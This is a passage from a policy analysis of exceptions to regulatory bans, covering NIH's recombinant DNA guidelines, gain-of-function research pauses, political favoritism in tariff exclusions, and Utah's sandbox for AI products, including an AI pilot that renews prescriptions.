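DEA renewed its telemedicine exception for years without testing whether skipping the examination harmed patients. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had just as little evidence about gene splicing, but it paid for experiments to get some. Scientists had voluntarily stopped some of this work in 1974 for fear of creating dangerous bacteria. By 1982 NIH had exempted many kinds of experiment from its rules and loosened the rules for most of the rest. A later pause, on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, lasted from 2014 to 2017. Officials made exceptions to that pause too, but these did not resolve how dangerous the research was, and in July 2026 the government prohibited federal funding for such research.

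### From a voluntary halt to graded containment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Typically they insert a foreign gene into a bacterium, which then copies the gene every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts that colleagues asked what would happen if bacteria carrying the virus's genes escaped from his laboratory. The bacteria might settle in people's intestines and spread a cause of cancer.

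In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments, including ones that would put DNA from tumor viruses into bacteria. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) reproduces the main requests. The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. In the same letter, the committee asked NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards, which could provide evidence for resuming the work.

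In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. After a general halt of seven months, they recommended going ahead with most experiments under containment that matched the likely hazard, and continuing to hold back a few that seemed too dangerous.

NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They applied to NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by the NIH official Talbot, describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 kept air flowing inward through the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

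The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. EK1 meant using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and send NIH data on its survival. Each kind of permitted experiment required a particular combination of physical and biological containment. The guidelines prohibited other experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins or deliberately releasing modified organisms into the environment.

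NIH acknowledged that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists" because there was little experience with the experiments and no adequate data.

Some cities did not want to rely on that judgment. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. The members knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977 without first requiring any laboratory to show a safety record, which none could have done. The board's narrow question and short deadline probably helped.

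### Thirty months without a revision

Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers also needed NIH's approval for every change to an ongoing project, which particularly annoyed them. But NIH had not written a procedure for changing the guidelines, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

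The scientific case for relaxing the guidelines existed well before that period ended. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH published a proposed revision in September 1977, held a hearing in December, and published a second proposal in July 1978 that filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*. Another hearing and 170 comments followed. The revised guidelines took effect on January 2, 1979, eighteen months after the workshop.

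Much of the opposition was about procedure. Environmental groups wanted more public control over the research, which a longer list of safe experiments would not have given them. NIH met part of this demand by expanding its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required each university's biosafety committee to include two people from outside the university to represent the community.

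The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also let anyone propose further changes. NIH would publish each proposal for comment at least 30 days before an open meeting of the advisory committee. The committee then voted, and the responsible official published a decision. Talbot lists 13 sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982, after none in the first thirty months. The FAA had no comparable routine for amending its rules based on what it learned from drone waivers.

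### The polyoma experiments

Berg's colleagues had feared that a gut bacterium carrying the DNA of a tumor virus could pass that DNA into its host's cells and infect the host. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH used polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, to test whether this could happen. Polyoma infects mice easily, so mice were a good choice for detecting any working virus that the bacteria delivered.

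The researchers first needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA was without any bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles, but a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough. Mice that ate at least a thousand times that amount did not become infected. These results made the main experiment easier to interpret, because they showed that the researchers could detect an infection from a tiny amount of DNA and that swallowing loose DNA did not endanger the mice. The researchers still had to find out whether living bacteria would protect the DNA in the gut and deliver it.

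The same team then put polyoma DNA into a weakened strain of K-12 in a high-containment laboratory, and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. The mice did not become infected. In a related experiment, the team did infect mice by injecting them with a virus that infects bacteria, engineered to carry two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. A mouse cell can cut one complete viral genome out of the joined copies and start making virus. Injecting the engineered virus was still far less efficient at causing infection than injecting polyoma itself.

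In May 1977, before the experiment began, opponents sued NIH to stop it, arguing that the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. In March 1978 a federal court refused to block the experiment, finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences. The opponents' question was fair, since the test deliberately created what the moratorium had been meant to prevent. NIH's best answer was that if the fear proved correct, the result would be some infected mice in a sealed laboratory, carrying a virus that was not known to make people ill.

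Others objected to the conclusions, and some took the infections from the double-copy DNA as a sign that the hazard was no longer hypothetical. I think they should have compared the hazard with that of live polyoma virus, which scientists could already work with. The experiments suggested that the virus's DNA was much less dangerous in bacteria than the virus itself. A better objection is that the team had tested only one virus in one weakened bacterial strain. The result showed little about hardier bacteria that thrive in the gut, or about bacteria that make a hormone or a toxin and could do harm without infecting anyone's cells.

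The experiments also deserve only limited credit for the revised guidelines, because their main results appeared in March 1979, two months after the guidelines took effect. NIH may have known the results earlier, since its own scientists did the work, but the Falmouth consensus about K-12 was already enough to support much of the revision. Talbot attributes the scientific support for the changes only partly to NIH's risk experiments. The experiments probably mattered more for the later relaxations, when NIH had published a plan for assessing risks and was updating it regularly.

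By 1983, thousands of laboratories had also made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without any demonstrated harm. This record is strong evidence against the risk of a bacterium that makes people sick within weeks, but weaker evidence against a risk of cancer, which can take decades to appear and would be hard to trace to a laboratory. The polyoma experiments tested for the infection that would have to precede cancer, so they could address the original fear without waiting for tumors.

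### Exceptions for large volumes

A leak from a fermenter holding hundreds of liters would release more bacteria than a leak from a flask, so NIH required its director's approval for certain experiments of more than ten liters. An applicant described the work, the advisory committee studied it, and the director decided. The approvals went to companies for products that included human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin (another hormone) and interferon, a protein that helps the body fight viruses.

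These companies didn't legally need permission. More than a dozen bills in Congress would have regulated recombinant DNA, and some would have extended the guidelines to private industry, but none passed. The companies submitted their proposals voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 of them had also registered their biosafety committees with NIH. Approval presumably reassured investors, neighbors and the officials who would later have to approve the drugs. It could not give a company the monopoly that worried Knight and Mitchell, because rivals could legally proceed without it. Under a binding ban they could not, so a waiver could create such a monopoly.

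NIH soon began replacing the individual decisions with general conditions. In April 1980 it published containment recommendations for large-scale work, so companies knew in advance what equipment and practices to use. It later left approval of most such work to local biosafety committees. Reviewers had seen similar applications for similar bacteria, so they could write down what they had been requiring.

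Scientists had originally opposed a large role for local committees because they did not want colleagues at their own universities second-guessing their experiments. They preferred a central office in Bethesda until they found out how slow it was. Fredrickson thought responsibility belonged with the institutions. Letting a company or a university supervise its own research is risky, and two outside members may not have much influence over a committee of experts. Self-supervision was more acceptable here because NIH had already judged most of the remaining experiments to be low-risk.

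NIH kept central control over the others. It replaced the 1976 prohibition on releasing modified organisms outdoors with a requirement for approval by the local committee, the national committee and NIH itself. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) still required all three approvals for one class of experiments. The 1978 revision had allowed for the guidelines' "eventual elimination when the need passes", in Fredrickson's words, but they were still in force almost fifty years later, and much of the supervision had outlasted the fear that had justified it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

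### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, but some researchers make viruses deadlier or easier to catch in order to learn how natural ones might evolve. Two groups made an avian flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air, and this led to a year-long moratorium on work with that virus, according to Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014 there were several safety incidents at federal laboratories. That October the government stopped releasing new funds for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases that coronaviruses cause.)

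The U.S. Government (2014) explained in an official FAQ that NIH had first identified 18 projects that might be affected by the pause. *Discover* magazine later reported that 21 studies lost funding. The government required work under its contracts to stop but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause did not apply to privately funded research, computer models or tests of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous.

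The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Researchers applied through the agency's staff, who referred promising cases to the head. Over the three years of the pause, NIH exempted ten of the 21 affected projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. Exempting almost half suggests that either the pause had covered a lot of useful work or the urgency standard was not very strict.

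These exceptions were poorly suited to answering the question behind the pause. An agency head had to decide whether the research was needed, but a project can be both urgently needed and very dangerous. Even if NIH had studied the projects closely, they would have provided little evidence of safety. If all ten had run for the full three years, or 30 project-years, without an accident, then by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as one accident per ten project-years. Accidents that start an epidemic should be much rarer, since most laboratory accidents harm nobody outside the building, and a record this short cannot measure their rate.

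The government had planned to end the pause once it adopted a new policy, after a review that it expected to take 12 months. The process, which included recommendations from its biosecurity advisory board and public meetings held by the National Academies, took more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework known as P3CO. Under this framework, department officials reviewed proposals to create especially dangerous pathogens before NIH could fund them. Permanent case-by-case review therefore replaced the pause. Officials had compared the risks and benefits at length, but they had not run a trial whose result was uncertain in advance.

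### Why no polyoma experiment was possible

The recombinant DNA moratorium was about a possible side effect. Scientists wanted to study genes or make insulin, and they feared that the bacteria they modified might also spread disease. An experiment could show that this did not happen. In dangerous gain-of-function work, the hazardous property is often what the researcher is trying to produce. If a researcher succeeds in making a flu virus spread through the air, a further experiment will not show that the virus is harmless.

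What remains uncertain is how often such a virus would escape and how far it would spread among people. Researchers can study parts of this safely. They can count needle injuries and equipment failures in laboratories that handle milder agents, or test filters and protective suits. But they can't release the virus to see whether it causes a pandemic, and ferrets are an imperfect guide to how it would spread in humans. The polyoma team could let the feared event happen in mice and then dispose of the mice. (Whether any feared behavior of general AI is specific enough to test at a comparably safe scale is a separate question.)

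The benefits of gain-of-function research are also harder to agree on than those of recombinant DNA. Anyone could evaluate recombinant insulin. Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it helps scientists recognize dangerous natural viruses and prepare vaccines, but a vaccine may have several sources, and it is hard to know what would have happened without a particular experiment. Reviewers under the P3CO framework had to weigh benefits against risks when they could measure neither well. I would not expect more approved projects to solve this measurement problem.

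### The prohibition after the 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH announced that it would terminate projects by foreign institutions in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the others at least until the new policy was in place.

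NIH officials disagreed over which projects to pause. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious-disease institute identified projects that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list. NIH's leaders regarded this as compliance with the order, which covered potential cases, but it also temporarily set aside the assessment of the staff who knew the projects best.

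*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus, all of which could spread through the air.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatments, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also prohibits creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

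Research that might produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding after review by a new independent board. The board must make sure that the project falls outside the prohibition, and the researcher must change the experiment if necessary to keep it outside. The policy does not repeat the 2014 power to exempt prohibited work. In a declared emergency, or for research critical to national security, an agency head can ask for the review to be completed within 30 days. Officials must also weigh possible medical benefits when they decide whether research is prohibited, so much of the discretion once used to grant exceptions will now be used to interpret the definition.

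An exception could be harder to see when it takes the form of a finding that the rule does not apply, because such a finding can look like routine paperwork, while a waiver shows that someone departed from the rule. The policy partly addresses this by requiring the board to publish an annual report on its recommendations and by letting it audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern. An institution can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

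Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hamper work against infectious diseases. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expected the policy to discourage all infectious-disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of the riskiest experiments, thought the wording was so unclear that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly.

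The White House must review the policy at least every four years. It is unclear what new evidence those reviews would use, because no federally funded laboratory may do the prohibited experiments. Privately funded laboratories still can, though an interagency group is considering how to regulate them. Institutions with federal life-sciences funding must report such work to the government each year. Those reports might eventually include useful information about accidents, but the government will treat them as confidential business information where appropriate.

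NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects paused in 2025 will stay paused until agencies have set up the review board and issued guidance. The policy gave agencies until October 18 to set up the board and until November 17 to publish guidance for institutions, although another passage gives them until January 2027 for agency-specific guidance. In September the 40 projects were still paused. The policy does not restart a project if an agency misses its deadline.

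## Tariff exclusions and the effect of political connections

NIH's 2014 funding pause affected about 21 projects, too few to show whether well-connected scientists were more likely to get exceptions. American tariffs provide a much better test of favoritism. Between 2018 and 2020, companies filed nearly 53,000 requests for relief from new tariffs on Chinese goods. One agency decided them all and published the requests and its decisions, so researchers could compare the results with public records of lobbying and campaign donations. Companies that lobbied were clearly more likely to succeed. Companies whose donations leaned toward the president's party also seem to have done better, but the evidence for this is weaker.

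### How companies got relief from the China tariffs

The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR), which answers to the president, began imposing the tariffs in July 2018. They eventually covered four lists of goods, at rates between 7.5 and 25 percent. An exclusion lifted the tariff on one product, normally for a year, for every company that imported it, including the applicant's rivals. This made an exclusion less useful as a favor than a waiver for one company, though an applicant could presumably describe its product so narrowly that few rivals imported it.

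*The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025) describes the main criteria. USTR considered whether the product was available only from China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product was important to Made in China 2025, a Chinese industrial plan. A small team of lawyers made the first decisions, relying heavily on information companies provided about themselves, and applicants could not appeal. USTR officials told GAO that no single factor was essential. For example, the agency might grant an exclusion for a product available outside China if the tariff would do enough damage.

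USTR denied 87 percent of the requests, mostly because the applicant had not shown severe harm. It approved about a third of requests on the first two lists but only about 5 percent on the third, which was by far the largest. Studies therefore have to compare requests within the same list, because a higher approval rate could otherwise reflect applying early rather than political favor.

### What donations did to a company's chances

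*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,015 requests with complete data from publicly traded companies. USTR granted 1,022 of these, or 14.6 percent. The paper measures political connections mainly by lobbying expenses and by donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs) in the 2016 election cycle. A corporate PAC gives candidates money collected from people such as managers and shareholders, while the company pays the running costs. The 2016 donations predate the tariffs, so companies could not have made them to win exclusions.

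They divided each company's political spending by its total assets, because large companies tend to spend more on everything. They then estimated how the chance of approval changed with spending, holding constant the company's size, profitability, research spending, investment and industry, as well as the product type and tariff list. They also controlled for approximations of USTR's criteria. The table gives their main estimates. A standard deviation measures how widely the companies' spending varied.

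| Difference between applications | Change in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more in donations to Republicans | +3.94 |
| One standard deviation more in donations to Democrats | −3.40 |
| One standard deviation more in lobbying | +2.15 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Finished product instead of a part or material | −1.7 |

An increase of 3.94 percentage points is large when only 14.6 percent of applicants succeed. The donations were small. For a company with $7.3 billion in assets, typical of the sample, one standard deviation was about $44,000 to Republicans or $13,000 to Democrats over the election cycle. Judging by share prices, an approval added about $51 million to the value of the median company, so a 3.94-point higher chance of approval was worth about $2 million per application.

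At such a low price, it is hard to believe that the donations themselves bought the exclusions. They may instead indicate a broader relationship, such as an executive knowing a senator well enough to ask for help. Fotak and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to win exclusions if they had hired lobbyists who worked in the Trump administration before or afterward. But donating to President Trump's inauguration did not help, which is surprising if officials were rewarding gifts to the president.

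The researchers estimated that political spending produced a net 94 additional approvals, about a tenth of the total. This figure subtracts approvals lost from approvals gained, so politics probably changed more than 94 decisions. Even so, most approvals would have happened anyway.

### Favors or useful information

A company that lobbies may get better treatment because officials owe it a favor, or because its lobbyists explain its problem well. Meco, a Tennessee company that makes grills, spent $40,000 on lobbying and received several exclusions, although its parts fell under the Chinese industrial plan. That looks suspicious, but nobody can tell from one case whether officials were returning a favor or Meco had shown that the tariff would close a factory.

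Fotak and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing donations to each party. If connections helped only by giving officials better information, donating to Democrats should have helped a company or made no difference, because a donation does not weaken a company's evidence about Chinese suppliers. The researchers therefore read the opposite effects of donations to the two parties as evidence that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents.

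Republican donors may differ from Democratic donors in how badly they need an exclusion, which could explain the results. To test this, the study left out companies from strongly Republican states, which China had targeted with its own tariffs, and industries that give heavily to Republicans. It also controlled for employment and for each company's exposure to political decisions. The effects of donations remained, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in several of these tests.

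The study's best comparison used 1,836 requests in which different companies asked to exclude products with the same customs code and received different answers. Within this group, donations to Democrats still reduced the chance of approval and donations to Republicans still raised it, though the evidence for the Republican effect was weaker. Comparing products with the same code rules out many alternative explanations, but not all, because one ten-digit code can cover many items and USTR judged each by its detailed description.

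About three-quarters of the requests from donors came from companies that had given to both parties, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of giving to each. When the researchers controlled for USTR's criteria but left out Republican donations, the effect of Democratic donations was no longer statistically significant. The apparent punishment for giving to Democrats therefore depends partly on comparing companies that gave similar amounts to Republicans. On balance, the average company that gave to both parties still had a better chance of approval.

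The estimate for strategic importance also conflicts with the study's data. The main model implies that being on the Chinese plan's list reduced the chance of approval by 67 percentage points, which the researchers explain by saying that USTR almost never approved such products. But 62 percent of the approved requests in their data were for products on the list. The donation estimates barely change without this variable, so the problem does not overturn the main result, but it means the study controlled poorly for one of USTR's main criteria.

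The sample also includes only about 360 companies, which filed an average of 19 requests each, for a total of 7,015. Roughly a third of those companies had a PAC, so a few unusual donors with many requests could have influenced the results considerably. Favoritism is still the best explanation for why the party mattered, but the size of the party's effect is uncertain.

### Studies of all the requests

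Fotak and colleagues left out private companies, which filed most of the requests. *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (Eldes, Lee and Osgood, 2025) covers all 52,746 requests. It uses lobbying disclosures to identify companies that had lobbied on these tariffs, which is a better measure than total lobbying expenses. Lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

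Larger companies got nearly all of the benefit. Among goods producers, lobbying added 40 points or more for large companies and about 4 points for small ones, a gain that could be chance. Among very large companies, lobbying added about 50 points for those without a subsidiary in China and almost nothing for those with one. The researchers concluded that officials had a limited number of exclusions to give and chose the companies that mattered most to the American economy. On this view, lobbying helped because it showed officials that a company cared enough about the tariff to spend money fighting it.

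Eldes and colleagues tested whether lobbying worked better for companies that gave to Republicans, and did not find such favoritism. Fotak and colleagues tested whether those companies did better overall. The results conflict less than they seem to, since both could be correct if, for instance, Republican donors got a sympathetic hearing whether or not they lobbied.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies in Republican areas were more likely to get exclusions. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that companies in a county where the Republican vote share was 10 points higher were about 10 percent more likely to get one. Eldes and colleagues compared states instead and found that companies in strongly pro-Trump states seemed, if anything, to do slightly worse. Counties give a finer comparison, but officials who wanted to help the president's voters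 had at least as much reason to consider a company's state as its county.

Other economists have found signs that lobbying did convey information. *Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie 2025) summarizes research by Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li on the full set of requests. Companies were more likely to succeed if they lobbied, filed through a representative or attracted a supportive public comment. When USTR rejected requests from such companies, it was less likely to cite insufficient information. It also took longer to decide their requests, which might mean that reviewers had more evidence to read or that someone important had asked them to look again.

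Yan built a mathematical model in which lobbying is a costly way to tell officials how much damage a tariff would do. In the model, lobbying raises the approval rate from 4.8 to 7.9 percent, directs relief to the products where it is most valuable and lowers the total economic cost of the tariffs by about 18 percent. But the model assumes that lobbying cannot change how much officials care about each group. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how useful the information was, but not to show that lobbyists provided only information.

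Chor, Grant and Li used their model to estimate what tariffs the government would set if it could not grant exclusions. The average tariff would be 20.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent with exclusions, because a government that can exempt the worst-affected products is more willing to set a high rate for the rest. They estimated that tariffs with exclusions cost the economy $14.4 billion, compared with $11.9 billion for tariffs without them. A legislature might likewise write a broader ban on AI if it expected to grant exceptions, and companies that did not get one would then be worse off than under a narrower ban with no exceptions.

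### The steel and aluminum exclusions

In March 2018 the government also imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, and the Commerce Department ran a separate exclusion program with narrower criteria than USTR's. Applicants had to show that American producers could not supply enough of the product or make it well enough, unless national security required an exclusion. American producers could object, and the department's inspector general audited the program. The China program, by contrast, had no congressional oversight, according to Lehigh University's *Politically Connected Corporations Received More Exemptions from U.S. Tariffs on Chinese Imports*.

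Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 requests for exclusion from the steel and aluminum tariffs, of which the department approved 89 percent. Neither donations nor lobbying had a statistically significant effect on approval, which depended strongly on whether an American company made the product and whether anyone objected. The researchers attribute the difference from the China program to closer oversight and greater transparency.

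This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Donations to Republicans, relative to company size, varied only about a twentieth as much among these applicants as among the China applicants, so their effect would have been hard to detect. The estimated effects of a given donation were slightly larger than in the China study and pointed in the same directions, but were so imprecise that they could easily be zero. The study therefore cannot rule out favoritism as strong as it found at USTR. Even if the programs did differ, the cause could have been the narrower criteria or the much higher approval rate, since an agency that approves almost every request has less room to favor particular companies.

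The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) reports that officials reconsidered several approvals after an objector complained, although the rules did not allow appeals. The auditors found no evidence that the department withdrew any of those approvals. Within days of hearing from an objector, officials also changed a screening criterion in a way likely to lead to more rejections. The auditors found no sign that applicants knew about the discussion or had a chance to respond. They also examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested companies, and found no official record of what the participants discussed in any of them.

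A later audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined a sample of 115 requests to which American producers had objected. Officials had recommended denying 47 of them even though the objector's information was missing or incomplete. Sometimes it was unclear whether the objector had enough factory capacity to make the product. The department also failed to record why it changed some decisions. Contested requests took an average of 270 days, against a target of 106.

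These problems suggest that any favoritism in the steel program may have helped the objectors. Fotak and colleagues could not have detected this, because they measured only applicants' political connections. A study of donations by American steel producers might have given a different result. The same risk would arise under a ban on AI if companies could object to their competitors' applications, since an established developer might know which safety concerns would cause the most delay.

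In December 2020 the department partly replaced individual decisions with General Approved Exclusions, according to the Mercatus Center's *Troubling Relief*. These were a form of conversion, because they covered certain products for every importer. In 2025 the second Trump administration reversed the process and invited American companies to propose imported products for the tariffs. Bloomberg Law's *Steel Importers Battle Their Competitors for Tariff Relief* reports that the department granted nearly all eligible requests in one round, covering 407 categories of goods. Importers could respond, but they were in a weaker position than before, when they could request exceptions that officials had to consider.

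Neither exclusion program did much to show whether the tariffs were a good idea. GAO found that the Commerce Department had not assigned anyone to regularly review whether the metal tariffs needed adjusting. USTR let three-quarters of its China exclusions lapse, while the tariffs remained. The requests contained much information about which products American companies could not buy elsewhere, but officials collected it to decide individual cases.

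### Political ties, money and merit

A company can win an exception because it has connections, can afford to prepare a good application, or deserves one. Regulators should want to decide on merit, but the tariff studies measure merit less well than the other two factors. They rely largely on what applicants reported about substitutes and harm, and no independent expert later judged which requests USTR should have granted. The stated criteria clearly had some influence. For example, applicants who admitted that they could buy the product elsewhere did worse, but other applicants may have learned from this not to admit it.

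The strongest evidence is that lobbying was associated with success, particularly for large companies. It does not quite show that money bought better applications. Small, medium and large companies that lobbied reported similar average spending, so spending does not explain why the large ones gained more. Large companies may have had better internal data or more employees whose jobs were at risk. Officials who favored no one could still have rejected a small company with an equally good case because it could not document the harm.

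The best evidence for the effect of political ties is the difference between Republican and Democratic donors, because neither better lawyers nor greater need easily explains it. This evidence comes from one agency under one president, and Fotak, Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a ProMarket article that they do not know whether other administrations would behave the same way. They consider it more important that American institutions allowed this behavior.

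The advantages of money and political ties also call for different remedies. Free help with applications would reduce the advantage of money, but it would not stop an official from rewarding a donor. Hiding applicants' names from reviewers might reduce the influence of political ties, but large companies would still submit better evidence. Knight and Mitchell's concern about insiders covers both advantages, and a regulator that addresses only one could mistakenly believe it had solved the problem.

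### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Nobody has measured whether published reasons, fixed criteria or outside audits reduce favoritism in tariff exclusions. That would require comparing similar decisions with and without the safeguard, and neither USTR nor the Commerce Department introduced one in a way that allowed this. The contrast between the two agencies' programs is the closest available evidence, but it is weak.

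The pattern appeared even though USTR published its decisions and gave reasons for its denials, and donations were also public. Investors may have noticed the pattern. When USTR approved a request from a company whose donations leaned strongly Republican, the share price barely moved, while approvals for other donors raised the price by about 2 percent over five days. Fotak and colleagues conclude that transparency is not a cure. But they could not have studied the program without published decisions, so publication is still worthwhile as a way to detect favoritism afterward.

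Fixed criteria probably make it harder for officials to favor friends, especially if an outsider can check whether an applicant meets them, but they give little protection if the agency can change them quietly. The Commerce Department's main criterion, whether an American company can make the product, is easier to check than severe economic harm. But officials still accepted incomplete evidence from objectors and changed a screening criterion after a private complaint.

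The audits were useful because they uncovered problems that the department had not disclosed. The inspector general recommended that officials record their reasons for changing a decision and that objectors provide a public summary of any confidential evidence. These measures are sensible and require little effort, but it is unknown whether they would have changed who won. By the time the auditors published their first warning, in October 2019, the department had decided more than 54,000 requests.

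An agency could test anonymous review as a safeguard by removing applicants' names from a random half of applications before reviewers read them. If connections mattered, well-connected companies should lose some of their advantage in that half. Researchers would need roughly 1,400 applications in each group they compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 14.6 and 18.5 percent, which is about the effect of Republican donations.

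A ban on general AI might attract a few dozen applicants for exemptions, and reviewers would probably recognize most of them from a description of their computers alone. With so few applicants, even severe favoritism could be impossible to show statistically. Outsiders would have to judge each decision individually, which they could do only if the authority published the evidence behind it and explained why it had treated similar applicants differently.

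## Sandboxes for AI products in Utah, Washington and the European Union

Utah's AI office already deals with about as many applicants as might seek waivers from a ban on general AI. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, officials asked for help evaluating about 40 proposals for new pilots. The office publishes the agreements it signs, so outsiders can check what each company got and on what terms. But it classifies applications as protected records, so it is hard to tell whether a rejected company had as good a case as an accepted one.

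Utah's sandbox has participants and some early results. In Washington, a Senate bill would let companies seek waivers from federal rules. The European Union's sandboxes mostly help companies comply with its AI Act.

### Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which are waivers that allow a named company to use AI in a way that a state law or rule would otherwise prevent. The head of the agency that enforces the law or rule must also sign. The company must show that it has the necessary skill and money, a plan for the risks, and a product that could substantially benefit consumers.

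An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The act also requires the office to learn from the program, a requirement the FAA's drone waivers lacked. Every year the office must report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation based on them.

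The first participants included ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The office later approved several medical pilots, including three in October 2026, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

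### An AI system that renews prescriptions

The best-documented pilot involves Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through AI and video visits with doctors. In Utah, a licensed clinician normally has to authorize a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to authorize a pharmacist to renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. The state's licensing division promised not to treat this as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on the prescription merely for relying on the AI.

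According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed professional remains responsible for the patient's care, and the licensing standards for that professional are unchanged. Those standards remain in law, but the division's second promise is not to enforce several of them against a doctor whose name is on a renewal but who never deals with the patient, although patients can still sue.

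Utah also can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signaled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, though the agency has signed no agreement.

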